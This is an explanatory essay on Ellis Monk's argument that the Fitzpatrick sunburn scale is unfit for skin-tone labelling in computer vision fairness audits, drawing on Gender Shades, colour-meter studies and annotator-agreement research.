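# Ellis Monk's critique of the Fitzpatrick scale in machine learning fairness testing

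## The Fitzpatrick scale and its use in fairness audits

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies human skin into six types, numbered I to VI, by how readily the skin burns and tans in sunlight. Dermatologists have used it since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers began using it in 2018 to check whether computer vision systems, which detect or classify what is in an image, work as well for people with dark skin as for people with light skin. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism (discrimination by skin tone), argues that the scale is unsuitable for this purpose because its inventor designed it to gauge tolerance of ultraviolet light and its six types distinguish too few of the darker tones.

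Monk said in a 2022 Harvard Gazette interview, *Teaching algorithms about skin tones*, that the Fitzpatrick scale "wasn't designed to classify diverse skin tones among different groups of people". Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, including Monk, repeat this point in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) and add that critics find the scale skewed toward lighter skin. Monk also created a rival ten-tone scale, which Google released in May 2022.

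### A dosing rule for psoriasis

Thomas B. Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised the scale in 1975 for PUVA, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis. The patient swallows a psoralen, a drug that makes skin more sensitive to light, and then receives a measured dose of ultraviolet A, which burns the skin if it is too large. Fitzpatrick created the scale because patients' appearance did not reliably predict how they would react. Doctors had been judging patients by hair and eye colour, and some fair-skinned patients had toxic reactions (Sommers, Fargo and colleagues, 2019, *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*). Patients who looked similar often did not tolerate the same dose, according to EyeWiki's medical reference article *The Fitzpatrick Scale*.

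Fitzpatrick's remedy was to ask people how painfully they burned after 45 to 60 minutes of noon sunlight in early summer, and how much of a tan they developed in a week. He used the answers to divide white skin into four types. People of type I burned and peeled easily and stayed burnt for several days. People of type IV had no burn after 24 hours and a good tan after seven days. Types II and III were in between.

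Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, followed in the 1980s. Sommers and colleagues date them to 1986. StatPearls' *Laser Fitzpatrick Skin Type Recommendations*, a reference article for clinicians, gives 1988, the year of Fitzpatrick's paper *The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI*. That title sounds like an assessment of a scheme already in use, so 1986 seems more likely.

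Adding types V and VI changed what the scale records. According to the review *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, types I to IV are based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, whereas V and VI are based on its pigmentation or on ethnic origin. The usual descriptions of the types still reflect this difference. The colour words below come from Sommers and colleagues' interview script; other versions differ slightly.

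| Type | Colour words | Burning | Tanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very fair | Always burns | Never tans |
| II | Fair | Burns easily | Tans rarely |
| III | Fair | Burns sometimes or moderately | Tans gradually to light brown |
| IV | Beige to olive | Burns minimally | Tans well, to moderate brown |
| V | Moderate brown | Rarely burns | Tans profusely, to dark brown |
| VI | Dark brown or black | Never burns | Usually no tanning description, only "deeply pigmented" |

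Accounts differ on whether colour played any part in the 1975 scale. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, the original questionnaire disregarded skin colour. Sommers and colleagues describe type I as pale skin with blue eyes and fair hair, and type IV as light brown skin with brown eyes and hair. But they also say Fitzpatrick added the questions about how skin reacts to sun because colouring alone had failed as a guide to the dose.

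*Fitzpatrick skin typing* (Sachdeva, 2009) gives another account of the scale's origin. It traces types I to III to a 1972 sunscreen study in Brisbane, where Fitzpatrick grouped fair-skinned Australians by their reaction to about an hour of midday sun. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the scale records a reaction to sunlight.

Doctors began using the scale to judge skin cancer risk only after it had been created for other purposes, though popular accounts often give cancer as the original reason. Simon, in *Lives saved by sociologist’s fix for skin tone bias*, a 2026 Harvard article about Monk's work, describes the scale's purpose as judging skin cancer risk in light-skinned people. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*, question whether doctors should use it that way. The historical error doesn't weaken Monk's argument, since a scale made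 to predict cancer would also have been made for something other than measuring colour.

### Phototype, skin tone and race

A phototype is a person's type on the Fitzpatrick scale, properly determined by asking about burning and tanning. Skin tone is the visible colour of the skin, mainly how light or dark it is. It varies across the body and over the year, so dermatologists distinguish constitutive colour, the colour of skin without sun exposure, from facultative colour, which includes the effect of a tan. Race is a social category, and the categories used vary from place to place. Sommers and colleagues analysed data from 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, 23 of whom called themselves *trigueña*, a Puerto Rican term for someone neither Black nor White.

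A colour meter is a calibrated instrument for measuring skin tone. An operator holds it against the skin, and it measures the skin's colour under its own light. The most relevant reading here is lightness, written L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. L* is one of three coordinates in CIELAB, a standard colour space from 1976. The other two, a* and b*, place a colour between green and red and between blue and yellow. Human skin generally has an L* between about 20 and 85. Sommers and colleagues took their readings on the inner upper arm, which gets little sun.

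Their data show that women with the same phototype can differ in both race and skin tone. Type III was chosen by 98 women who identified as White and 22 who identified as Black. The mean L* of everyone in type III was 60.3, with a standard deviation of 8.5. A hypothetical White woman in this group with an L* of 69 and a Black woman with an L* of 52 would each be about one standard deviation from the mean. The second woman's skin would be about as dark as the average in type V, which was 51.1.

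### Gender Shades

A fairness audit tests whether a system's error rate differs between groups of people. The auditor runs the system on test cases with known answers, each labeled with the person's group, and counts the mistakes for each group. Auditors have used the Fitzpatrick scale to assign these labels.

*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, made the scale familiar in computer vision. It examined commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type rather than race, arguing that skin colour varies widely among people who identify as Black in the United States and that racial categories shift between countries and over time. They considered skin type more visually precise. They also had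 a technical reason to look at skin, because default camera settings favour lighter skin and a badly exposed face is harder to analyse.

Existing photo collections were no use for the purpose. Buolamwini labelled… 

or perhaps Gebru did, for the paper credits only "one author"… the faces in two of them by skin type, and lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the second, Adience. So the authors built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Of these, 661 sat in South Africa, Senegal or Rwanda and 609 in Sweden, Finland or Iceland. All six parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and the two groups of countries lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits came from government websites under permissive licences, with fairly steady pose and lighting.

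Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, assigned Fitzpatrick types from the portraits without asking the parliamentarians how their skin burns or tans. A board-certified surgical dermatologist provided the definitive labels. Buolamwini and Gebru knew that a type estimated from a photograph, without the questionnaire or a colour meter, could easily be off by one, so they pooled types I to III as "lighter" (681 people) and types IV to VI as "darker" (589 people). After pooling, an error of one type puts a person in the wrong group only if it confuses type III with type IV. The choice of countries also made the divide between the two groups sharper.

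The percentages below are error rates on the full set.

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's system, in other words, got about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women wrong, and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. The overall figures, between 6 and 12%, give no hint of this. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of a system's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. Its group sizes fit the simpler meaning better: the share of each group that the system misclassified.)

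Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The gap remained, although the lighter-skinned groups were small. Error rates ran from 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and from zero to 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone was responsible, because darker skin might go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the systems' training data.

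"Gender Shades", the 2018 paper that popularised the use of the Fitzpatrick scale in fairness audits, described the scale as skewed towards lighter skin, with three categories for people whom others see as White, and as "fairly coarse" for the rest of the world. It still used the scale as a "scientifically based starting point". The paper thus made part of Monk's criticism four years before Google released his alternative.

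### From faces to pedestrians and model documentation

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) extended the scale's use from faces to pedestrians on the road, crediting *Gender Shades* for the idea. They tested whether the kind of software that self-driving cars use to detect pedestrians misses darker-skinned people more often. Their images came from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. Online workers saw each pedestrian cropped from the image and chose between types 1–3, types 4–6, "cannot tell" and "not a person". In a trial with crops of all sizes, even a single annotator gave the same image different labels on different occasions, so the researchers kept only pedestrians that filled at least 10,000 pixels. They labelled the 487 pedestrians in the validation set (the images held back from training to test the detectors) themselves.

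The detectors scored consistently lower on the darker group, by between 4 and 10% in average precision, a standard measure of how well a system finds and outlines objects. This evidence is weaker than that of *Gender Shades*. Only 100 of the 487 pedestrians were in the darker group, and by the study's own calculation a score from so few could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the gap. But the gap also appeared in the larger training set and across many models and training settings. The study used little of the Fitzpatrick scale beyond the line between types III and IV.

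*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which Gebru also co-authored, recommended the practice. A model card is a one- or two-page record that developers publish with a machine learning model, giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. The abstract lists Fitzpatrick skin type as an example group, beside race, geographic location and sex. For computer vision, the paper suggests that the "visual presentation" of age, gender and Fitzpatrick skin type may be relevant. Strictly, a tendency to burn has no visual presentation, so the phrase makes sense only if "Fitzpatrick skin type" has become another name for skin tone.

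Meta's first Casual Conversations dataset, a collection of videos for fairness testing, followed in 2021. Participants stated their own age and gender, but Schumann and colleagues note that Meta relied on annotators to judge skin tone. The annotators used Fitzpatrick types. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, a survey study that Monk co-wrote, describes the scale as the "industry standard" for evaluating skin tone in machine learning.

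## Why a scale of sun response does not measure skin tone

On 2 February 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a public meeting about pulse oximeters. These are small clips that estimate the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin, and they may be less accurate on dark skin. The rules required manufacturers to test each device on two "darkly pigmented" people, or 15% of the group. Monk, in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, his slides for the meeting, asked who counts as darkly pigmented and argued that the Fitzpatrick scale is the wrong way to decide. He gave self-driving cars that miss darker-skinned pedestrians as another example of technology failing on dark skin, and his argument carries over to fairness audits almost unchanged. Spelled out, it runs:

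1. The Fitzpatrick scale records how skin burns and tans.
2. Burning and tanning are a poor guide to skin tone.
3. To test a system that works through a camera or light sensor, one needs to know skin tone.
4. So the scale is unfit for such tests.

If burning closely tracked skin tone, an auditor could use one as a stand-in for the other, whatever Fitzpatrick designed the scale to measure in 1975. The critique therefore depends mostly on the claim that burning and tanning predict skin tone poorly.

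The Fitzpatrick scale records burning and tanning, but types V and VI have always rested partly on colour. Ware, Dawson and colleagues point out in *Racial limitations of fitzpatrick skin type* (2020) that dermatologists also commonly use the scale to describe skin colour and ethnicity. Monk also counts it among "prior skin tone scales" in the abstract of his 2023 preprint, *The Monk Skin Tone Scale*. In practice the name covers both a questionnaire about sunburn and a rough colour chart, and the argument that the scale was designed for a purpose other than measuring skin tone is aimed at the questionnaire.

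### Is the scale reliable even for sunburn?

In his slides, Monk calls the scale "inconsistent even when used as intended" and cites two dermatology studies, one by Eilers and colleagues (2013) and the other *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race are significant but incomplete predictors*, by He, McCulloch and colleagues (2014). Eilers and colleagues compared people's reports of their own type with a dermatologist's judgment, using an instrument reading of melanin, the skin's pigment, as a check. The dermatologist was more accurate, which supports Monk because Fitzpatrick meant people to report their own type.

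The study by He and colleagues is a less apt citation. They surveyed 3,386 people, asked how their skin reacts to half an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and had them match the inside of the wrist to a colour chart. They then predicted each person's phototype from race, sex and the colour of skin, hair and eyes. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.92 of a type, which they attribute to the limits of appearance and race as predictors, not to the scale. They call self-reported phototype the "gold standard" for sensitivity to ultraviolet light, though they concede that most of the supporting studies had white participants.

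Their survey is better evidence for Monk's other claim, that burning and tanning are poor indicators of skin colour. About 78% of respondents chose one of the two lightest colours on the chart, yet 44% put themselves in type V or VI. Every racial group included all six types, and 11% of Black respondents chose types I to III. However, respondents matched themselves to the chart, and a colour meter gives a more reliable test.

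### Phototype against the colour meter

Monk also showed slides from October 2020 by a team at the Maryland Test Facility, which tests face recognition and similar systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. The team's full study, *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021), compared phototypes with colour meter readings for 345 volunteers, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White. Each volunteer chose one of six descriptions of how skin burns and tans. An operator held the meter against each cheekbone, and the researchers averaged the two lightness readings.

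They measured the association with Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. It is based on whether, in each pair of volunteers, the one with the higher phototype also has the darker skin. Tau is 1 (ignoring the sign) if this is true of every pair, and 0 if it is true as often as the reverse.

Tau was 0.51 between phototype and lightness and 0.68 between race and lightness, so a division into Black and White tracked skin tone better than six phototypes did. The margin is probably wider than it looks, because two volunteers of the same race count as a tie. With groups of these sizes, ties cap the usual version of tau at about 0.71, so the 0.68 for race was close to the maximum.

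Within each racial group, tau for phototype fell to 0.23. Most of the overall association arose because Black volunteers most often chose type VI and White volunteers type III. One could guess a volunteer's race from their phototype, and their skin lightness from their race, but could learn little about who within a group was darker. This is a problem for anyone who uses the scale to avoid racial categories, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*. Phototype still added some information beyond race. Race alone accounted for 72% of the variation in lightness, phototype alone for 48%, and the two together for 77%.

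A sample of only Black and White Americans makes race look like a better predictor than it is, because it leaves out most people with intermediate skin tones. The same laboratory later ran a larger study that also included Asian and Hispanic volunteers. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, analysed 1,747 people and found that measured skin colour and race together accounted for only 30% of the variation in self-reported phototype. In their model, the expected phototype differed by less than three types between the lightest and darkest skin in the sample, a span of about 40 points of lightness. When the same people matched their skin to a palette of colours, a similar model accounted for about twice as much of the variation. So people can judge their own skin colour fairly well when they are asked about colour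 rather than sunburn.

### Lightness in photographs

Howard and colleagues also examined whether skin tone can be determined from a photograph at all. They used about 6,400 face photographs of the 345 volunteers, some taken with nine devices on the day of the test and the rest with various other devices over the preceding one to five years. All were taken at one facility with standard office lighting. Software identified the skin in each face and averaged its lightness.

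A single person's readings spanned 38 points on average among Black volunteers and 39 among White volunteers, while the two groups' averages were only 13 points apart.

That comparison is a little unfair. Each volunteer had about 18 photographs, and the gap between the lightest and darkest of 18 is bound to be wide, whereas an audit may use only one picture of each person. The correlation between the photographs and the colour meter is a better guide to how far one can trust a single picture. (This is Pearson's correlation, where 1 means that the points lie on a straight line.)

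| Photographs | Correlation with the colour meter |
|---|---|
| Different devices, different days | 0.45 |
| Same day, after adjusting for each device's average | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected against a neutral grey background | 0.92 |

Differences between cameras caused most of the error in measuring skin tone from photographs. A photographer who controls the camera and background can therefore get a good measure of skin tone without a colour meter. Researchers who gather pictures from the web can't control either. The parliamentary portraits in *Gender Shades* fall between these cases, with fairly steady lighting but presumably many different cameras.

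This problem applies to any skin tone label taken from uncontrolled photographs, including labels on Monk's own scale. It is unrelated to sunburn or the number of Fitzpatrick types.

Unlike the software, human annotators can allow for a dark picture. Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 people photographs of eight faces from three cameras. One camera made faces about 22 points darker than another did, yet the annotators' ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 2 to 4 points. But at the same measured lightness, they rated White faces about two steps lighter than Black ones on ten-step palettes, equivalent to 13 to 18 points. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White annotators all did this. Eight faces are too few to establish the size of the bias, and the experiment did not use Fitzpatrick types, but nothing obvious about the I to VI labels would prevent the same bias.

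### How noisy labels can make race look like the cause

Bad measurements of skin tone can also lead an auditor to the wrong explanation. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation. Face recognition software gives two photographs of the same person a similarity score, and if the score is too low it fails to recognise the person. The researchers invented such scores for their 345 volunteers with a formula:

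score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

Lightness is the colour meter reading. Age and lightness are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. The formula does not include race, so an analysis that finds an effect of race is mistaken.

The researchers then approached the data as an auditor who does not know the formula would. They fitted a regression with gender, age, lightness and race as candidate variables, and kept only those that improved the fit enough to justify including them. They did this on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers.

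When lightness came from the meter readings, 97.2% of the regressions kept lightness as a variable and 16.5% kept race. When it came from the photographs, taken with different devices on different days, 29.2% kept lightness and 99.6% kept race. The estimated effect of lightness dropped from its true value of 0.01 to 0.003.

This happened because race and true lightness were closely related among these volunteers. Once the lightness readings became noisy enough, race indicated true lightness better than the readings did, so the regression attributed the effect to race. An auditor misled by such a result might tell a company to collect more training photographs of Black people when the problem was the camera's exposure.

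Howard and colleagues chose the formula and the amount of noise in their simulation, so it proves that the mistake can happen but not that any particular audit made it. Random mislabelling mixes the lighter and darker groups together, which makes a real gap between them look smaller and does not usually create a new one. An error that affects both the label and the system is more dangerous. In an underexposed photograph, for instance, a face may look darker to the annotator and also be harder for the software to analyse, which would exaggerate the effect of skin tone.

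### Fitzpatrick labels without the questionnaire

The annotators in *Gender Shades* and the pedestrian study judged Fitzpatrick types by eye, so their labels might follow skin tone more closely than people's real phototypes do. The weak link between self-reported phototype and skin lightness therefore does not directly show that these labels measure skin tone poorly.

Howard and colleagues reply that such labels are not Fitzpatrick types. They argue that a scale consists of its categories and the method for sorting people into them, so changing either creates a new scale that needs its own validation. On this view, the auditors were using an untested six-step colour scale and calling it by the name of a medical one. Monk made a related point at the meeting, according to the transcript, FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2024).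 He said that nobody ever really standardised the scale, so two versions downloaded from the internet may not match.

The reply seems right about the name, and some researchers have since changed their terms. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, distinguish "clinical" types, recorded in person, from "estimated" types, judged from an image. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity* uses the term "perceived Fitzpatrick" scale. The scale may still work despite being mislabelled, but that has to be tested.

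Groh and colleagues had three dermatologists assign Fitzpatrick types to 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions. They compared these labels with those from two online crowds, run by the labelling companies Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and from software that estimated the type from the image's colours. The ranges below show the variation among the dermatologists.

| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type |
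|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% |
| Software | 27–40% | 69–76% |

Groh and colleagues conclude that crowds can label such images about as reliably as dermatologists, except for the hardest ones. On images where the two crowds' labels differed by more than one type, the crowds sometimes agreed with the dermatologists significantly less than the dermatologists agreed with one another.

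Agreement within one type is a lenient standard on a six-type scale. The dermatologists placed between 71 and 76% of the images in types II to IV, so labeling every image type III would have come within one type of their ratings about three-quarters of the time. The Scale AI crowd clearly beat that rate and the Centaur Labs crowd beat it by a smaller margin, but the software did not beat it.

Pooling the types into "lighter" and "darker", as *Gender Shades* did, removes much of the disagreement between raters. Based on Groh and colleagues' counts for two of the dermatologists, the pair would have put about 36 of some 310 images, or 12%, on opposite sides of the line between types III and IV. They disagreed about the exact type for almost half of the images. An audit that reported results for all six types separately would be subject to that higher rate of disagreement.

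*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) found that different people gave substantially different ratings to the same face photograph, even with example pictures to guide them and after the researchers had corrected the colours. However, after colour correction, it also found agreement of 96% or better between human and automated ratings on MORPH, one collection of faces.

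These results are compatible if individual annotators are inconsistent but their average is stable. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), Krishnapriya and colleagues averaged six people's judgements of each image, and the averages were broadly consistent with the software's ratings. Groh and colleagues found that the correlation between the Scale AI crowd's average and one dermatologist's labels rose from 0.74 with three answers per image to 0.84 with twelve, and levelled off near 0.88.

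Averaging removes errors that differ between annotators but leaves any bias they share, such as the one Cook and colleagues found for race. Groh and colleagues had no colour meter readings, so their figures show how well people agree with one another but not whether they are right. At the same FDA meeting, Carolyn Hendrickson, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, presented instrument measurements from a study of about 480 hospital patients. The researchers had assigned patients to Fitzpatrick groups by eye, and the groups overlapped broadly in measured skin colour. Hendrickson called the groups a "very imprecise" way to categorise dark skin.

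A Fitzpatrick label that one annotator assigns from a single uncontrolled photograph is weak evidence of skin tone. Labels that are averaged and pooled into two groups are good enough to detect a large gap in error rates, but not to show how errors change from one tone to the next.

### Does an audit need skin tone?

Whether skin tone is the right thing to measure depends on the kind of error. Howard and colleagues cite one earlier study in which face recognition software more often mistook two African Americans for the same person than two White people, and skin tone estimated from the images did not explain the difference. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports a similar result. Among photographs of African American men, those most likely to produce false matches had skin tone ratings similar to those of ordinary ones. Howard and colleagues also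 cite a study in which the software more often failed to match two pictures of the same African American, and low skin reflectance explained this better than race did, although not on every camera.

These negative results call for some caution because they all rely on skin tone estimated from images, and the simulation shows that noisy estimates can hide a real effect. Still, skin tone plausibly matters most when errors start with the light that reaches the camera, and less when the software was trained on too few faces of a certain shape. How easily a face burns is irrelevant in both cases. So Monk's conclusion holds for phototypes properly determined by questionnaire, even if skin tone turns out to be only part of what an auditor should record.

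*Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026), an article in the June issue of the dermatology journal *Cutis*, also recommends that doctors use the scale for its original purpose, estimating how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and add other descriptions when they need to record colour. Instruments measure pigment more precisely but are harder to fit into routine appointments, and no alternative is generally accepted yet.

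## Why six types say too little about darker skin

Monk's second objection applies even if an auditor ignores sunburn and treats the six Fitzpatrick types simply as colours. Most of the types describe lighter skin, leaving few for brown and black skin, which varies widely in tone. Because an audit gives one error rate per type, it can't reveal differences within a type, so a system could fail badly on the darkest skin without anyone noticing.

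In the version of the scale that Monk showed the FDA, only types V and VI cover dark brown and black skin. Other researchers have also objected that this is too few. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing computer vision systems, uses the Monk scale partly because the Fitzpatrick scale "lacks variance in darker skin tones". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) raises the same problem for audits of image generators.

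Monk's complaint is part of a larger theory of inequality. In *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Monk argues that official categories such as race encourage a presumption of "no meaningful differences within a particular category". One slide puts the education gap between Black and White Americans aged 25 to 44 at 10.2 months, and the gap between light- and dark-skinned Black Americans at 15.4 months. A researcher who compared only Black and White averages would miss the larger gap.

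### Range and granularity

The objection combines two possible faults, one in the scale's range and the other in its granularity. Range is the span from the lightest tone to the darkest, and granularity is how finely the scale divides that span. A short ruler marked in millimetres, for example, has a small range but fine granularity.

Monk argues that the shades used for the Fitzpatrick scale cover a restricted "intermediate" range, so people with very light skin may find them all too dark and people with very dark skin may find them all too light. This criticism can only apply to colour charts, since Fitzpatrick's questionnaire has no shades and the words "dark brown or black" set no limit at the dark end. In an audit, a restricted range also makes the scale less granular, because if the darkest patch on the chart is too light, annotators will still choose it for everyone with darker skin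 and so put them all in the last category.

Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, provide measurements that bear on both faults. They examined 789 adults with two instruments and three visual scales. Their main measure was the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness with b*, the blue-to-yellow coordinate:

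ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180° / π

Lower angles mean darker skin. For example, at a b* of 15, an angle of −30° corresponds to an L* of about 41, and −50° to about 32.

Of the participants, 14% had an angle below −30°, the cutoff for dark skin. The Monk scale classed 16% as dark, while the Fitzpatrick scale, judged by eye, classed 26% as dark. Only 7% had an angle below −50°. Even if the Fitzpatrick dark group included all of them, they would make up only about a quarter of it, so an average for the group would mostly reflect people with lighter skin. The Monk scale also covered the widest range of lightness of the three visual scales. Monk co-wrote the study, though the angle readings came from instruments.

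However, more categories don't guarantee more uniform groups. *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a conference poster by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, compared both scales with instrument readings from the forearms of 517 adults in the Netherlands. The measured angle had an average standard deviation of 13.7° within a Fitzpatrick type and 11.8° within a Monk category. Going from six categories to ten narrowed the spread by only about a seventh, and neighbouring categories overlapped considerably on both scales.

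### Black Californians and the four original types

Monk cites *Measuring Skin Cancer Risk in African Americans* (Pichon, Landrine and colleagues, 2010) to show how poorly the scale serves people with darker skin. The researchers asked a random sample of 2,085 Black adults in California how their skin usually reacts to its first half-hour of midday summer sun without sunscreen. Respondents could choose one of the scale's four original types or an option the researchers had added, "none of the above describes me".

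| Answer | All respondents | Without those who chose "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Type II | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Type III | 9.1% | 22.1% |
| Type IV | 26.8% | 65.5% |
| None of the above | 59.0% | – |

The standard questionnaire has no "none" option. A researcher using it would count the 59% who chose "none" as missing answers and conclude that about two-thirds of Black Californians are type IV. The people left out would also differ from those counted, since about 75% of them never used sunscreen, compared with about 45% of the others.

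This is strong evidence against the questionnaire, but it supports Monk's point about range only indirectly. Pichon and colleagues did not offer types V and VI and did not ask about skin colour. They blame the words "burn" and "tan", which they take to mean turning red and turning brown, and suggest asking instead whether the skin itches, flakes, hurts or gets darker. The wording of type IV may also have contributed. The methods section gives it as "rarely burn, tan easily", which does not exactly fit someone who never burns, although the abstract has "never burn". If the wording did contribute, the scale covered too narrow a range of reactions to sunlight, rather than of skin colours.

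Monk also quotes a statement that the scale gives darker-skinned people a "restricted range of options" that misses variation in their skin colour. This is the claim an auditor needs, but the slides give no source or data for it.

### An invented audit

A broad skin-tone category can hide a high error rate for some of the people in it. In a hypothetical audit, the darkest category holds 1,000 images, 200 of which show the darkest skin. The system makes 50 mistakes on those 200 images, an error rate of 25%, and 40 mistakes on the other 800, a rate of 5%. The audit reports only the overall rate of 9%, so readers can't tell that the system fails on a quarter of the darkest faces.

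Splitting the category would expose the problem, but each new group has fewer images and therefore a less certain error rate. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* images is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 images, a measured rate of 25% means the true rate is probably between about 19 and 31%, which is clearly worse than 5%. With only 20 images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44%, and even that range is a rough estimate because the sample is so small.

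The undivided category would be even less informative in that case, showing an error rate of about 5.5% with 800 ordinary images and 20 of the darkest skin. So it hides the failure most when there are few images of very dark skin, which is also when finer categories help least. An auditor in this situation needs more pictures of dark-skinned people at least as much as a better scale.

Finer categories are also harder for annotators to apply. Suppose they put 50 of the 200 darkest images in a lighter group and 50 lighter images in the darkest group. The measured error rate for the darkest group falls from 25% to 20%, and the rate for the rest rises from 5% to just over 6%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14. This is a realistic worry, since dermatologists in the study by Groh and colleagues disagreed about the exact Fitzpatrick type of nearly half the images.

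A coarse audit is still useful, since a large gap between two broad groups is good evidence of a problem. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because a failure on a small part of one group may not show up in that group's average.

### Do people find themselves on the scale?

Google product manager Xango Eyeé also argues that if a scale doesn't represent most people with darker skin, a developer who tests a model with it doesn't know how well the model works for them. Eyeé makes this argument in Google's *A closer look at the research*, published the day the company released the Monk scale.

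For *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Google and Monk asked 2,214 people in the United States how well they felt represented by the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale and the 40-shade palette of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's cosmetics brand. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, especially if they had darker skin, were people of colour or were women. The difference between the Monk scale and the Fenty palette was not statistically significant.

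That last result suggests that the range of shades matters more to people than the number of shades, since a palette with four times as many did not do detectably better. Having fewer shades also makes images easier to label. Google describes reliably rating pictures on a 40-point scale as "an almost impossible task".

But a scale can make people feel represented without measuring skin tone accurately. Courtney Heldreth, the Google psychologist who led the survey, describes its aim as finding the "subjective moment where people can see their skin tone on the scale". In an audit, an annotator usually chooses the label, not the person in the picture. People might feel well represented by a scale whose neighbouring tones annotators can't tell apart. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Monk had designed one of the three scales, and three of the other four authors worked at Google,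 which was building that scale into its products.

The survey is still some evidence about the range of skin colours a chart covers. Cook and colleagues found that people judge their own skin colour fairly well when asked about colour, so if many dark-skinned people can't find theirs on a chart, the chart probably lacks it.

Some support comes from researchers with no connection to the Monk scale. *A National Exploration of Medical Students’ Views Surrounding Skin Color Terminology* surveyed 367 students at 22 British medical schools, and 56% placed themselves between or outside the six Fitzpatrick skin tone images. In their comments, students asked for more darker tones. The 56% combines two faults in the scale, since students who fall between two images need finer steps and students who fall outside them need a wider range.

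### Coarser labels in training

Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, tested how label granularity affects models that tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. They first trained separate models on types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, each with 165 images. Then they merged the two lighter groups and trained a new model on 165 images drawn from the mixture. They repeated everything 20 times and always tested on 50 images from each group.

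They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For types I–II, the score fell from 0.87 with the separate model to 0.84 with the merged one, a statistically significant drop. For types III–IV, it fell from 0.89 to 0.86, a drop that Shah and colleagues report as not significant.

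This result shows rather little about fairness audits, though Shah and colleagues take it as a reason to move away from the Fitzpatrick scale. They changed the groups used to choose training images but kept the same groups for reporting errors. They also merged only the lighter types. Types V and VI were combined throughout because one of the two image collections supplied them that way, so the experiment could not show what happens when very dark skin gets its own category. The merged model also had fewer training images from each of the original groups, which may be enough to explain the drop.

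A study they cite, by Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, is closer to Monk's argument. It examined race and clinical risk and found that coarse race data conceals disparities. Coarse skin tone categories raise the same statistical problem, although the study doesn't show how large the problem is in that case.

### Red and yellow

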